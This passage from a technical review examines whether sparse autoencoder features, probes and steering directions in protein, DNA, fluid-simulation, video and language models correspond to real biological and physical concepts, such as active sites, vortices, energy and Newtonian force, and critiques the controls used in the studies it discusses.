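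Migliorini and colleagues also used the features to predict Boltz-2's estimates of how tightly a molecule binds, reaching an $r^2$ of 0.528 with 291 of the 16,384 features. Most of the ten most influential features in each layer were active on the bound molecule rather than the protein, and bound molecules have few labels to match features with.

### Recognising relatives or recognising chemistry

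A feature can pass all these tests without representing the concept it is named after. Proteins in the same family descend from a common ancestor and usually have similar sequences. If a network learns a feature that recognises a family, that feature could match any concept the family's members share, such as the active site, the few amino acids that carry out an enzyme's reaction. Simon and Zou divided their proteins into two samples at random, so many proteins in the second sample probably had relatives in the first.

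ESM-2 seems to have both family-specific and more general features. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) concluded in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* that it combines the two to represent a protein. Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*. Some of their features correspond to terms, from the broadest to the most specific, in the Gene Ontology, a hierarchy of standard descriptions of what proteins do. Others correspond to single families, such as NAD kinase. Their SAE spread the information in 480 neurons over 20,000 entries, according to MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*.

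F1 tends to be higher for specific features. Simon and Zou describe three features with similar directions that all match the beta barrel (a tube-shaped structure) of one group of bacterial receptors. The feature with an F1 of 0.998 responds only to those receptors. The other two, with scores of 0.793 and 0.611, also respond to beta barrels in other proteins. They score lower because the label is narrow, although a general beta-barrel detector is arguably more interesting for a network to have learned.

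To test how much a probe's performance depends on protein family, one can fit it on some families and test it on others. Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) did this in *RumiFold* for several networks, using VenusX, a benchmark of labelled sites in proteins. They measured AUPR, which is roughly precision averaged over all levels of recall. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores the share of positions that have the concept.

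| Known concept | ESM-2 (3 billion parameters), standard split | ESM-2, new families | ESMC, standard split | ESMC, new families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active site | 0.860 | 0.154 | 0.707 | 0.151 |
| Binding site | 0.923 | 0.327 | 0.842 | 0.252 |
| Conserved site | 0.912 | 0.261 | 0.788 | 0.261 |
| Short motif | 0.917 | 0.514 | 0.812 | 0.433 |
| Domain | 0.615 | 0.471 | 0.578 | 0.593 |

The probes identified active sites well on the standard split but poorly in new families, while domain scores changed much less. This suggests that simple probes mostly detect the active sites of particular kinds of enzyme rather than active sites in general. The networks might still represent a more general concept in a form that these probes can't detect. There may also be little to generalise, since active sites can look very different across families.

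At least one ESMC feature appears to respond to the same structure in different protein families. This structure, the nucleophilic elbow, positions the reactive atom in many enzymes and has evolved independently in dozens of families. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that the feature was active at the elbow in 75 of 99 enzymes, which had 25 different overall folds. Shared ancestry can't easily explain this, so it is better evidence of a biochemical concept than a near-perfect score within one family. The evidence would be stronger with a figure for precision. It would also help to compare the feature with a plain text search, because many of these elbows share a short sequence pattern that such a search could find.

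Laboratory experiments provide a check that doesn't depend on database labels. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares features with experiments that measure the effects of many mutations. Some mutations weakened a concept feature, such as one for an ATP binding site. The more positions at which this happened, the more function the protein had lost in the laboratory, even though the researchers did not use those measurements to train or select the features. This links the features to protein function, but it doesn't show that ESM-2 uses them to make its predictions.

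### Descriptions written by AI agents

Because database labels cover only a minority of features, researchers have asked language models to describe the others. For each of 1,200 features, Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table of proteins with database notes and the feature's maximum strength in each protein. Claude wrote a description and then used it to predict the feature's maximum strength in other proteins. The median correlation between the predicted and true values was 0.72. How well a feature's description worked was only weakly correlated (0.11) with how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot labels.

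This test is easier than it sounds because Claude could see each new protein's name, family and known functions, and had to predict only one number for the whole protein. If a feature responds to one family, a description that names the family will let Claude predict that number well, even if the description is wrong about what the feature marks inside the protein.

Biohub has published a description of every feature in one SAE for ESMC. According to Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAE reads layer 60 of the 6-billion-parameter model and has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at each position. AI agents wrote the descriptions by comparing the features with protein databases. The preprint for this work is by Candido, Hayes and colleagues (2026).

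*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the categories that the agents assigned. The largest are structural motifs (3,096 features), binding sites for other molecules (2,984) and domains (2,254). Another 1,189 features have descriptions related to catalysis.

According to Yoo, GPT-5 agents wrote and checked the 16,384 feature descriptions. For each feature, they looked at the Swiss-Prot proteins that activated it most strongly, proposed a description, and tested it in repeated rounds on held-out data. This design is sound because a description that fits only the proteins used to write it should fail on new ones. But neither Yoo's talk nor Biohub's model card gives the share of descriptions that passed, or how accurately they predict where a feature will be active.

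Other evidence suggests treating these descriptions with some caution. Lu and colleagues trained an SAE of the same size on ESMC's final layer and could attach a database label to only 21.3% of its features. They used a different layer, and a feature can have an accurate description without matching a database entry. Still, the contrast shows that having a description for every feature does not mean that every feature matches a database entry. Different features can also have overlapping names. The feature that Hu and colleagues found most informative about hydrolases, a large class of enzymes, has "nucleophilic elbow" in its description, but it is not the elbow feature that Neurohive discusses.

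Hu and colleagues tested many features at once by using them to classify 4,868 microbial enzymes into 161 types of reaction. A linear classifier given only the identities of the 64 most active features in each protein was right 78.9% of the time. BLASTp, the standard tool for finding related sequences, reached 80.5% by assigning each enzyme the reaction type of a known relative. Adding the features' activation strengths raised the classifier's accuracy to 85.6%.

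The harder test was to leave out one type of reaction entirely and predict which of seven broad enzyme classes its members belonged to. Predictions from the features were correct 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a classifier based on runs of three amino acids and 14.3% for guessing. The features therefore carry information about enzyme chemistry beyond short sequence patterns.

These results don't test the descriptions, because the classifier would score the same if the descriptions were shuffled. The individual features are also less informative than their names suggest. The elbow feature has a mutual information of 0.025 with enzyme class, less than 5% of the information needed to tell hydrolases from the other enzymes in the sample.

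### Does learning to fold add concepts?

The VenusX comparison above comes from a study of RumiFold, a model that Lu and colleagues built to predict protein structures and answer questions about proteins in ordinary language. They started with Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose chat model, and gave it ESMC's final-layer activations for each amino acid as input. RumiFold processes a protein twice to predict its structure. When it answers a question, it can use only what the second pass stored for each amino acid, which Lu and colleagues call the model's memory.

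They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the ESMC input and on the memory, so the input is a baseline for what RumiFold adds. A feature received a label only if it predicted a Swiss-Prot concept in new proteins better than features from an untrained SAE did. The middle columns of the table show how many concepts have their own feature.

| SAE trained on | Domains and motifs (of 179) | Binding sites (of 141) | Active sites (of 69) | Features with a label |
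|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMC input | 37 | 17 | 7 | 21.3% |
| RumiFold's memory, before Gene Ontology training | 50 | 32 | 13 | 13.6% |
| RumiFold's memory, after Gene Ontology training | 64 | 35 | 19 | 13.7% |
| Untrained SAE | – | – | – | 1.1% |

RumiFold's memory has fewer labelled features than the ESMC input but covers more concepts. Most labelled features in the input detect families. Family detectors are also the most common kind in the memory, where only about one feature in a hundred is specific to a kind of amino acid position. The best of these position-specific features include one for histidines that bind ubiquinone (F1 0.96) and one for cysteines in disulfide bonds (F1 0.75).

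The increase from 7 active-site concepts to 19 is not clear evidence of rediscovery. Training on Gene Ontology terms, which state what an enzyme does, may well have produced the last six. Training may also have helped with some of the first 13, because an earlier stage taught RumiFold to list a protein's functional residues, including its active site, and probably came before the 13 were counted.

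The baseline is also weak because it uses an SAE on ESMC's final layer, which was the worst layer Lu and colleagues tested for finding proteins with similar functions. An SAE on an earlier layer might have found more than 7 active-site concepts.

In a version of RumiFold trained only to fold proteins, Lu and colleagues measured how many of each protein's ten nearest neighbours in activation space shared its functional class. The share rose from 37% in the ESMC input to 54% after folding training, compared with 4% by chance. Active sites also became easier to identify from the activations on the standard split, where the AUPR rose from 0.707 to 0.789, but in new families it fell from 0.151 to 0.101. Learning to fold seems to group proteins by function without producing a more general concept of an active site.

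Lu and colleagues intervened on RumiFold's memory, though nobody has yet removed or strengthened the labelled features to see whether the model uses them. In 1,448 enzymes that RumiFold correctly called catalytic, they replaced the catalytic amino acids and their close neighbours with the simple amino acid alanine. This changed RumiFold's answer for 32% of the enzymes, compared with 3% when they replaced random positions. They then restored the original memory at the catalytic positions only, leaving the sequence mutated. This recovered 90% of the lost answers, compared with 3% when they restored the memory at other positions.

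RumiFold's answers therefore depend on what it stores at catalytic positions, at least for some enzymes. This doesn't mean it can find active sites in general. Across 369 enzymes, its attention picked out the labelled active sites only about as well as a simple measure of how deeply an amino acid is buried in the structure.

The earlier finding that attention tracks contacts also holds in RumiFold, where it was tested with an intervention. After folding training, 39 attention heads in the folding-only version closely tracked which amino acids touch, but none did when the added training was switched off. Turning off the four best contact heads lowered the accuracy of the predicted structures from 0.836 to 0.677 on a scale from 0 to 1, while turning off four random heads left it at 0.832 on average. This is good evidence that the network uses the concept of contacts it appears to have learned.

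### A named feature on new genomes

Researchers have applied SAEs to other biological networks, including models of gene activity in single cells and DNA models such as Evo 2, which was trained on genomes from across the tree of life. One of Evo 2's SAE features is supposed to mark prophages, stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome, and this label is easy to test.

The LAMBDA benchmark tested this feature on new genomes. The feature's mean correlation score was 0.636, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. A classifier that used the same model scored 0.680. The feature was noisy in some genomes, so its average score is a poor guide to its performance on any particular genome.

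The feature's name is reasonably accurate. Evo 2's SAE learned the feature without prophage labels, and the feature identified prophages almost as well as a classifier built for the task. The classifier's small lead suggests that the model contains some information about prophages that this feature misses. Someone who wants to annotate prophages and has labelled genomes would do better to train a classifier.

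## Which physical quantities have been found in physics models?

Physicists first looked for known quantities in small networks designed to make those quantities easy to see. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) built one such network, SciNet, in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*. Its encoder compresses a set of observations into a few numbers, and its decoder answers a question about the system from those numbers alone. A physicist can plot each number against a textbook quantity to see whether they match.

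For a damped pendulum, SciNet received 50 positions over five seconds and had to predict the position at some other time, using three internal numbers. One varied almost linearly with the damping and another with the spring constant. The third hardly varied, which is correct because the pendulums differed only in damping and spring constant. For a collision between two particles, SciNet had a single internal number, which came to track the total angular momentum, a quantity the collision conserves.

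In the best-known example, SciNet received the positions of the Sun and Mars in the sky as seen from Earth and had to predict later ones. Its two internal numbers were combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. This resemblance to Copernicus's Sun-centred model owes much to the design. Iten and colleagues simulated circular orbits and allowed the internal numbers to change only by a fixed amount at each step. On circular orbits, angles measured from the Sun change at a constant rate, unlike angles measured from Earth. Any weighted sum of the two Sun-centred angles also changes at a constant rate, which explains why SciNet learned mixtures. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeated the set-up with a network that learned how its internal variables change, and again found mixtures of these angles changing at a constant rate.

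The pendulum result also depended on the experiment's design. Training encouraged SciNet's internal numbers to be statistically independent, and the simulated pendulums varied damping and spring constant independently. SciNet shows that a network can find textbook variables when its structure and data favour them. Large simulators don't have SciNet's bottleneck, so researchers have to search thousands of activations for them.

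### Adding and removing vortices in Walrus

Walrus is a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, developed by the research group Polymathic AI. The group trained it on nineteen kinds of simulation, including stellar physics, plasmas, sound waves and ordinary fluids. It predicts the next state of a system from several successive earlier states.

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, looked for directions in its activations by contrasting simulations. They began with shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other at different speeds. The boundary between the layers can stay smooth (laminar) or roll up into vortices. They ran Walrus on shear flows with 18 combinations of physical settings that produced vortices and 10 that stayed laminar. They recorded the activations in the last of its 40 blocks, put them on a common scale, averaged each group and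 subtracted:

$$\Delta_{\text{vortex}} = \mu_{\text{vortex}} - \mu_{\text{laminar}}.$$

Both groups covered the same range of Reynolds numbers (the ratio of a flow's inertial forces to its viscous forces), so the direction can't simply separate thick fluids from thin ones.

To test the direction, they added a multiple $\alpha$ of it to the activations at every step of a new forecast, then rescaled the activations to their original overall size. Walrus used its own predictions as input for later steps, so the effect of an edit could build up.

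Subtracting the direction from a flow with two large vortices gradually flattened them into smooth, parallel layers. This alone would be weak evidence, because Walrus predicts changes from one state to the next, and an edit that suppressed all change would also leave the smooth starting state in place. Adding the direction to a laminar flow is a harder test, and it produced well-formed vortices at strengths of about 0.4 to 0.5.

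The same method also gave directions for diffusion and speed. To find the diffusion direction, the team contrasted flows with the same Reynolds number but a fifty-fold difference in how fast a dye-like tracer spreads. Adding this direction blurred the boundary between the layers, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary. To find the speed direction, they contrasted identical simulations sampled at different time intervals. Adding it made a vortex form earlier, and subtracting it delayed the vortex.

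They then took directions built from shear flow and applied them to other systems.

| Direction | System | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vortex | Fluid heated from below | Convection starts earlier and grows larger | Less convection |
| Vortex | Two compressible gases | More and larger rotating structures, especially along shock fronts | Fewer and smaller ones |
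| Speed | Two compressible gases | Shock fronts advance faster, and some rotating structures appear | Shock fronts advance more slowly |
| Vortex | Reaction between two chemicals | Moving spots turn into spirals | Not described |

The last vortex result is the most surprising because the chemical simulation has no flowing fluid. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have learned an abstract idea of rotation. But the same chemical equations produce spirals under other settings, so the edit may only have pushed Walrus towards another of that system's patterns. One could test between these explanations by adding random directions of the same size and counting how often spirals appear.

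Fear and colleagues judged all of these effects by comparing images of the predicted fields. They do not report how much vorticity an edit added or any comparison with random directions. The shear-flow tests also used physical settings that had contributed to the vortex direction, so the transfer to other systems is the more important result.

### Did the edit change the physics or paste in a picture?

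The direction came in two versions. The full version has a separate value for each place and time in the forecast, and the averaged version has one value per channel, applied everywhere. Subtracting the full version from a laminar flow reduced rotation and also inverted the pressure field, producing roughly the mirror image of the result of adding it. In the heated fluid, both adding and subtracting the full version increased convection.

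A picture of a vortex would behave the same way. A direction with a separate value for each location can contain the average shape of the vortices it came from, and subtracting that shape leaves its negative. The version averaged over locations can't contain a shape, so its effects are better evidence for a general concept. Adding it to the shear flow produced a smaller, less well-formed vortex, even at a strength of 0.7, but subtracting it produced a natural-looking laminar flow. In the heated fluid, adding it increased convection and subtracting it reduced convection, as expected from its name.

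Editing the last block before the decoder is close to editing the output, so the result gives little evidence about how the earlier 39 blocks compute a flow. Later steps pass through the whole network, but the edit has already changed their input. Walrus may be correctly forecasting the vortex that would grow from a small artificial disturbance, or it may be redrawing the flow at every step to look more like a vortex. Fear and colleagues raise this question and leave it open.

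One of their observations fits the first explanation. A small edit was enough for a flow already close to forming vortices, and the other fields stayed reasonable, but a flow far from that point needed a much larger edit, which made the pressure and velocity unphysical. Some of this distortion can be measured. For example, the fluid in the shear-flow simulations is incompressible, so as much fluid should enter every small region as leaves it, with or without an edit.

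### Ranking 22,528 features by enstrophy

In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) searched the same model, Walrus, without building a direction in advance. They trained an SAE on 2,816 activations in its 20th block, using 112 simulated shear flows. The SAE learned 22,528 features, of which 32 could be active at each position.

To decide which features to inspect, they compared them with enstrophy, the total swirling in a flow. If $u$ is the velocity and $\omega$ the vorticity, then for an incompressible flow like theirs

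$$\mathcal{E} = \int_\Omega |\nabla u|^2\,dx = \int_\Omega |\omega|^2\,dx,$$

where $\Omega$ is the whole simulated area. Squaring the vorticity means that clockwise and anticlockwise vortices add up instead of cancelling.

For one reference simulation, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald added up each feature's strength over the whole area at every time step and computed its Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ with enstrophy, which compares only the order of the values. The best feature reached 0.85. To estimate what chance would produce, they shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times and recalculated the correlations, which gave a threshold of 0.30. But about 10% of all features, or more than 2,000, passed that threshold (6% by another count in the same paper). They conclude that enstrophy doesn't distinguish well between features.

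The threshold was probably far too easy to pass. Shuffling turns a smooth curve into noise, whereas enstrophy and most feature strengths change gradually. Two unrelated quantities that both decline gradually can have a rank correlation of 1. The problem is especially severe here, because no outside force drives the flow. In two dimensions its enstrophy then obeys

$$\frac{d\mathcal{E}}{dt} = -2\nu\int_\Omega |\nabla\omega|^2\,dx,$$

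where $\nu$ is the viscosity. The right-hand side is never positive, so enstrophy falls throughout the simulation. Ranking the time steps by enstrophy therefore puts them in reverse order of time, apart from numerical error. Within one simulation, a feature that merely faded as the flow aged would score as well as one that tracked swirling.

The rate of change of enstrophy is a better test because it needn't rise or fall steadily. The best feature for it scored 0.50 against a threshold of 0.48, but this is no evidence of a match because that feature was the best of more than 20,000. Across all the simulations, the best correlation with enstrophy itself was 0.88. If this correlation was calculated by ranking the time steps of different simulations together, time alone is a less likely explanation, because the simulations don't all start with the same enstrophy.

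Rosenfeld and Sonnewald examined the features more directly by mapping where they were active in three simulations with different viscosities or rates of tracer diffusion. At an early time step, the ten features that ranked highest across all simulations had very similar maps in two of the three. One was active in the bands of fluid moving one way, another in the bands between them, and others beside regions of high enstrophy. By later steps, the same features had changed position or broken into scattered patches, even around vortices of similar shape. In the third simulation, they showed little pattern at any time.

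Walrus's errors complicate the interpretation. Its prediction for a single step looks identical to the simulation, but its energy spectrum, which shows how much energy the flow has at each scale, is systematically wrong. Compared with the reference simulation, it has too little energy at medium scales and too much at small ones. Enstrophy gives extra weight to small scales, so a forecast can look right and still have the wrong enstrophy. This also limits what images can show about steering.

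### How both studies can be right

One study found a direction that controls vortices, and the other found no feature with a stable role in them. These results are compatible if Walrus spreads information about rotation over many features. If a quantity is the sum of 100 independent features with equal variance, each feature has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ with the total. Subtracting the average activations of one group from those of another combines all 100 features into one direction, and moving along it changes the total greatly.

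The studies also examined different blocks and kinds of forecast. Fear and colleagues edited the last block during long forecasts, whereas Rosenfeld and Sonnewald analysed the 20th block during single-step forecasts that always started from correct data. A simple vortex direction might form only in Walrus's later blocks. Pushing activations along a direction could also produce vortices even if Walrus doesn't normally rely on that direction. In the neutrino model, for example, one feature affected the output mainly because any change to it produced activations unlike the model's usual ones.

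Rosenfeld and Sonnewald did not intervene on their features, so they don't know whether the patchy ones affect the forecast. They also can't rule out that the SAE or the choice of block causes the patchiness. Neither study repeated its analysis on an untrained copy of Walrus. A next experiment could be to steer with groups of SAE features and measure the resulting enstrophy. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) tries SAE-based steering on another type of fluid simulator.

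### Comparing with networks that learned other equations

Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, ran the missing control on much smaller networks. A physics-informed neural network takes a place $x$ and a time $t$ and returns the value $u$ of some field there, such as a velocity. Training penalises it wherever $u$ fails to satisfy a given equation. One of the equations was Burgers' equation, a simple model of how shocks form:

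$$u_t + u\,u_x = \nu\,u_{xx}.$$

The subscripts stand for rates of change in time and space. The term $u\,u_x$ describes the fluid carrying itself along (advection), and $\nu u_{xx}$ describes smoothing by viscosity (diffusion).

The researchers calculated each term from an independent solution, fitted linear probes for it, and repeated the analysis on untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. They used these networks as the control instead of shuffling because every concept they tried passed a shuffling test easily. A probe beat 95% of the comparison networks for only 16 of 25 concepts, and the best single SAE feature did so for 13. For the smooth spreading of heat, probes scored close to 1 on every network, trained or not.

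A feature that tracks time can be mistaken for one that represents another physical quantity. In a network that had not learned to solve an equation for a wave moving at speed 30, one feature had a correlation of 0.96 with $x - 30t$, the coordinate that moves with the wave. That coordinate depends mostly on $t$ in the region studied, and the correlation was −0.04 after the researchers removed the effect of time.

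For the main test, Patil and colleagues recorded five predictions before training networks on three new equations, and all five held. The table shows the probes' $r^2$. The last column is a baseline that predicts each term with a cubic polynomial in only $x$, $t$ and the network's output.

| Equation and term | Trained network | Level that 95% of comparison networks stay below | Polynomial baseline |
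|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, advection | 0.993 | 0.558 | 0.84 |
| Burgers, diffusion | 0.991 | 0.149 | 0.36 |
| Modified Burgers, advection | 0.996 | 0.819 | 0.81 |
| Modified Burgers, diffusion | 0.988 | 0.616 | 0.58 |
| Advection–diffusion, advection | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.96 |
| Advection–diffusion, diffusion | 0.998 | 0.224 | 0.70 |

The diffusion terms are the most convincing, because neither the comparison networks nor the output can account for them. The equation was part of the training, so this isn't full rediscovery, although nobody gave the networks the values of its terms. It is unclear whether the networks learned the equation or just the shape of its solution, because none of the comparison networks had learned the same solution. Testing a network trained to copy the Burgers solution from data, without the equation, would show which.

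Results from these networks also support the idea that physical quantities are spread across many features. In an earlier Burgers network, a probe on the whole layer recovered the steepness of the shock with an $r^2$ of 0.85, while the best single feature reached only about 0.17 (a correlation of 0.41). Removing a feature that matched a concept changed the solution mostly where the concept was large. For some equations and layers, but not others, it also made the network violate its equation more than removing a comparable feature did.

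### Direction and plausibility in video models

Unlike Walrus, which receives physical fields such as pressure and velocity, a video model receives only pixels and has to infer motion from them. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two families of networks that learn by predicting hidden parts of videos. They wanted to know whether such models contain something like a physics engine, the part of a video game that stores each object's position and velocity and uses them for every calculation.

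One set of probes classified videos as possible or impossible. In the impossible ones, an object vanished, changed shape or suddenly reversed its path. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to between 85% and 95% roughly a third of the way through the network. Other probes predicted the motion of a ball in 392 computer-generated clips. They could decode speed from the first layers, but could decode direction reliably only at the depth where accuracy on the impossible videos rose.

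We would expect a physics engine to use direction when judging whether an event was possible. Joseph and colleagues looked for a link between the two by comparing the subspaces used by the direction probes and the possibility probes. Each subspace consists of all the directions in activation space that combinations of the probes' weights can form. A subspace with $k$ of $d$ total dimensions contains on average a fraction $k/d$ of any random direction. At layer 8 of the smallest V-JEPA 2 model they studied, the direction probes covered 136 of 1,024 dimensions, so chance predicts an overlap of 13.3%. The measured overlap was 12.9%, and it stayed close to chance from the middle layers onwards.

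The two abilities did depend on some of the same processing. When Joseph and colleagues stopped attention heads at the critical depth from combining information from nearby places and times, the $r^2$ for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on impossible events fell from 78% to 62%. Accuracy at classifying still images hardly changed. They conclude that the models use shared processing to compute task-specific information and have no compact set of physical variables that every task reuses.

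The evidence against a physics engine is weaker than the near-zero sharing suggests. A cube that turns into a cone is impossible whichever way it is moving, so direction is irrelevant to judging some of the test videos. A physics engine could also use direction to detect an impossible event and store the result in a separate subspace. Removing the direction subspace and checking whether the impossible-event probe still works would test this more directly.

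Direction of motion was also much harder to steer than vortices were in Walrus. Changing the activations along one probe direction left an average error of more than 80°, but changing them along all the probe directions at layer 8 reduced it to less than 0.5°. These errors were measured with a probe, so they show how widely the information is spread, not how the model would predict the ball's path. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the difference from Walrus comes from the training data and objective. Some of the difference may also come from the method, because subtracting group averages can combine many dimensions in one step.

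### Energy in a language model

Earlier experiments found that a transformer trained on orbits failed to apply Newtonian mechanics to new tasks. In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) instead studied Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model not specially trained for their task. They simulated three masses joined by springs and wrote the positions into the prompt as a list of numbers. The model had to continue the list by predicting the third mass's position at each step, given the correct positions of the other two. Its predictions improved as the history in the prompt grew from 32 to 512 steps.

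They then measured the correlation between each of the model's 5,120 activations per layer and several physical quantities. These included the kinetic energy $T$, the potential energy $V$, the total energy $E = T + V$ and the Lagrangian $L = T - V$, from which physicists can derive a system's equations of motion. None of these quantities appears in the prompt. The strongest correlations were with the Lagrangian, mostly in the middle layers, and they grew with the length of the history. Correlations with $T$, $V$ and $L$ were higher when the forecast succeeded than when it failed, while correlations with the position of the third mass were lower.

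The result for total energy needs the most caution. Energy is constant within each trajectory, so a correlation can only reflect differences between trajectories, and the analysis used only the 20 successful ones. With so few independent values, the best of 5,120 unrelated activations would reach a correlation of about 0.7 by chance if each activation stayed constant during a trajectory. Song and colleagues also tested random numbers of the same size as the energies, and these correlated much less with the activations. This control is fair only if each trajectory received a single random value.

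The prompt also doesn't contain enough information to determine the true energy. It gives positions but no masses or spring constants, and multiplying every mass and spring constant by ten would multiply the energy by ten without changing the motion. At best, the model represents something that rises and falls with kinetic or potential energy as the masses move, so "energy-like" describes these activations better than "energy".

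To find out whether the model used the energy-related quantities, Song and colleagues estimated how much a small change in each activation would affect the probability of the predicted digits. They didn't try steering because they saw no clear way to build a direction for a continuous physical quantity. In the middle layers, activations that correlated more strongly with the energy-related quantities also tended to have more influence when the forecast succeeded, but there was little such relationship when it failed. This suggests that the energy-like activations contribute to good forecasts, but their influence was estimated only for tiny changes, and nobody altered the activations to check it. In nearly all the failures, the model's output collapsed to an almost constant value, so they may not represent failed forecasts in general.

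The peak in the middle layers appeared in every Qwen3 model tested, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, and was higher in the larger ones. Gemma 3 and Ministral 3, two other families of language models, showed different patterns across their layers.

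## Can a model predict well and match known concepts, yet lack the right theory?

The energy-like activations that Song and colleagues found in a language model are quantities, numbers that vary from one input to another. The vortex direction in Walrus is also a quantity, even though adding it changes the forecast. To predict motion, a physicist also needs a law, which connects quantities and holds over a wide range of conditions. A model might instead use a shortcut, a rule that matches the law's answers on familiar inputs but not on others.

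Gravity shows how similar a law and a shortcut can look. A planet at distance $r$ from a star of mass $M$ accelerates towards the star at

$$a = \frac{GM}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant. A network trained only on our solar system never sees $M$ change, so it could learn $a = k/r^2$ with a fixed number $k$. This shortcut works for every planet from Mercury to Neptune, but it gives half the right answer for a star twice as heavy as the Sun. Researchers could find distance and acceleration in the network's activations, and changing them could alter its output, just as in a network that had learned the whole law.

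### Teaching a planet predictor about forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network has learned a theory by examining how it generalises from a small amount of new data. Someone who knows Newton's law can work out the forces along a whole orbit after seeing only a few of them. They call their test an inductive bias probe, where inductive bias means a network's tendency to learn some rules rather than others when the data allow many.

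1. Choose a theory and list the variables that determine everything in it, called the state. For a planet and a star, these are the two masses, the relative position and the relative velocity.
2. Make up many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means training it further so that its weights change.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs. If the network generalises by state, inputs with similar states should get similar answers, and inputs with different states should usually get different ones.
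5. Compare the results with those of an oracle, a simple model that receives the state directly.

Unlike a linear probe, this test changes the network it examines.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next position with an $r^2$ above 0.9999. But on the inductive bias probe, which used 100 datasets of 100 examples each, its outputs were often similar for very different states and different for similar states.

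They then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. On our own solar system, with the correct force supplied at 1% of the points, its predictions were poor. On thousands of other systems, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The correct formula is $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the star. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, including

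$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \quad\text{and}\quad F \propto \cos\!\left(\sin\!\left(\frac{0.48}{m_1}\right)\right).$$

When an oracle based each prediction on the two most similar labelled states, symbolic regression found the correct law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample, but the formulas are weak evidence for that. If $m_1$ is in solar masses, it is at most 0.001 in these simulations, so the first formula is constant to within a few parts per million. The second changes greatly with tiny changes in mass. Symbolic regression would probably produce formulas like these from predictions with no simple pattern. The experiment shows that the fine-tuned network had no usable law of force, but it does not show that the network had five different laws.

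The board game Othello is a clearer example of a shortcut. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a move-predicting network to output the board. The boards it produced were often wrong but still had the same legal moves as the true board. The network's original training had rewarded little more than predicting legal moves.

The inductive bias probe can miss useful knowledge. On Othello, a transformer pretrained to predict moves scored no better on the probe than an untrained one. But when both were fine-tuned to judge which player had more pieces on the board, the pretrained transformer was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. One likely reason for the poor probe score is that the probe's datasets assigned 0 or 1 to each board at random. A network that treats similar boards alike will do badly at fitting random labels, although treating them alike helps with counting pieces.

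### Is fine-tuning a fair test?

One objection is that the main orbit simulations don't provide enough information to recover the force. The planets are so much lighter than their stars that a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so no one could work out that mass, or the force that depends on it, from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly answered this objection with another experiment, in which the two bodies had similar masses and the network saw two correct outputs from every test orbit, but the results were still poor. In the solar-system test, they had also rescaled the forces on each planet so that its mass didn't matter.

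A more serious objection is that fine-tuning may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (*The Observer Effect in World Models*, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment but froze the network and fitted a linear probe for force to its activations. The table shows average results on 50 test sets with settings outside the training range.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average percentage error |
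|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5 |

Fine-tuning had changed the later layers most and weakened their information about speed and distance, but not about mass. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, so the network was learning from a much narrower set of examples than before.

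Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. Internò and colleagues tested several networks that forecast a supernova simulation poorly. Linear probes on the frozen networks predicted the total internal energy with a correlation of about 0.2 at best, but fine-tuning a whole network raised the correlation to 0.71. The extra accuracy came from the labels used in fine-tuning.

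These results are good evidence that a network can fail after fine-tuning even when it has the relevant information. They are weaker evidence that the orbit network had learned Newton's law. The average error of 24.5% is large. Newton's law multiplies $1/r^2$ by the masses, but the formula extracted from the probe's predictions added $1/r^2$ to a separate term containing $r$ and the star's mass. The baselines also don't include an untrained network.

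There is a simpler reason to expect a force probe to succeed. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's position $\mathbf{x}$ changes according to

$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{x}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the acceleration $\mathbf{a}_t$ bends its path. Rearranging the equation gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions. If a linear probe can read the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one, it can also read the acceleration, however the network made its prediction. Finding the acceleration therefore does not show that the network calculated it from a law of gravity.

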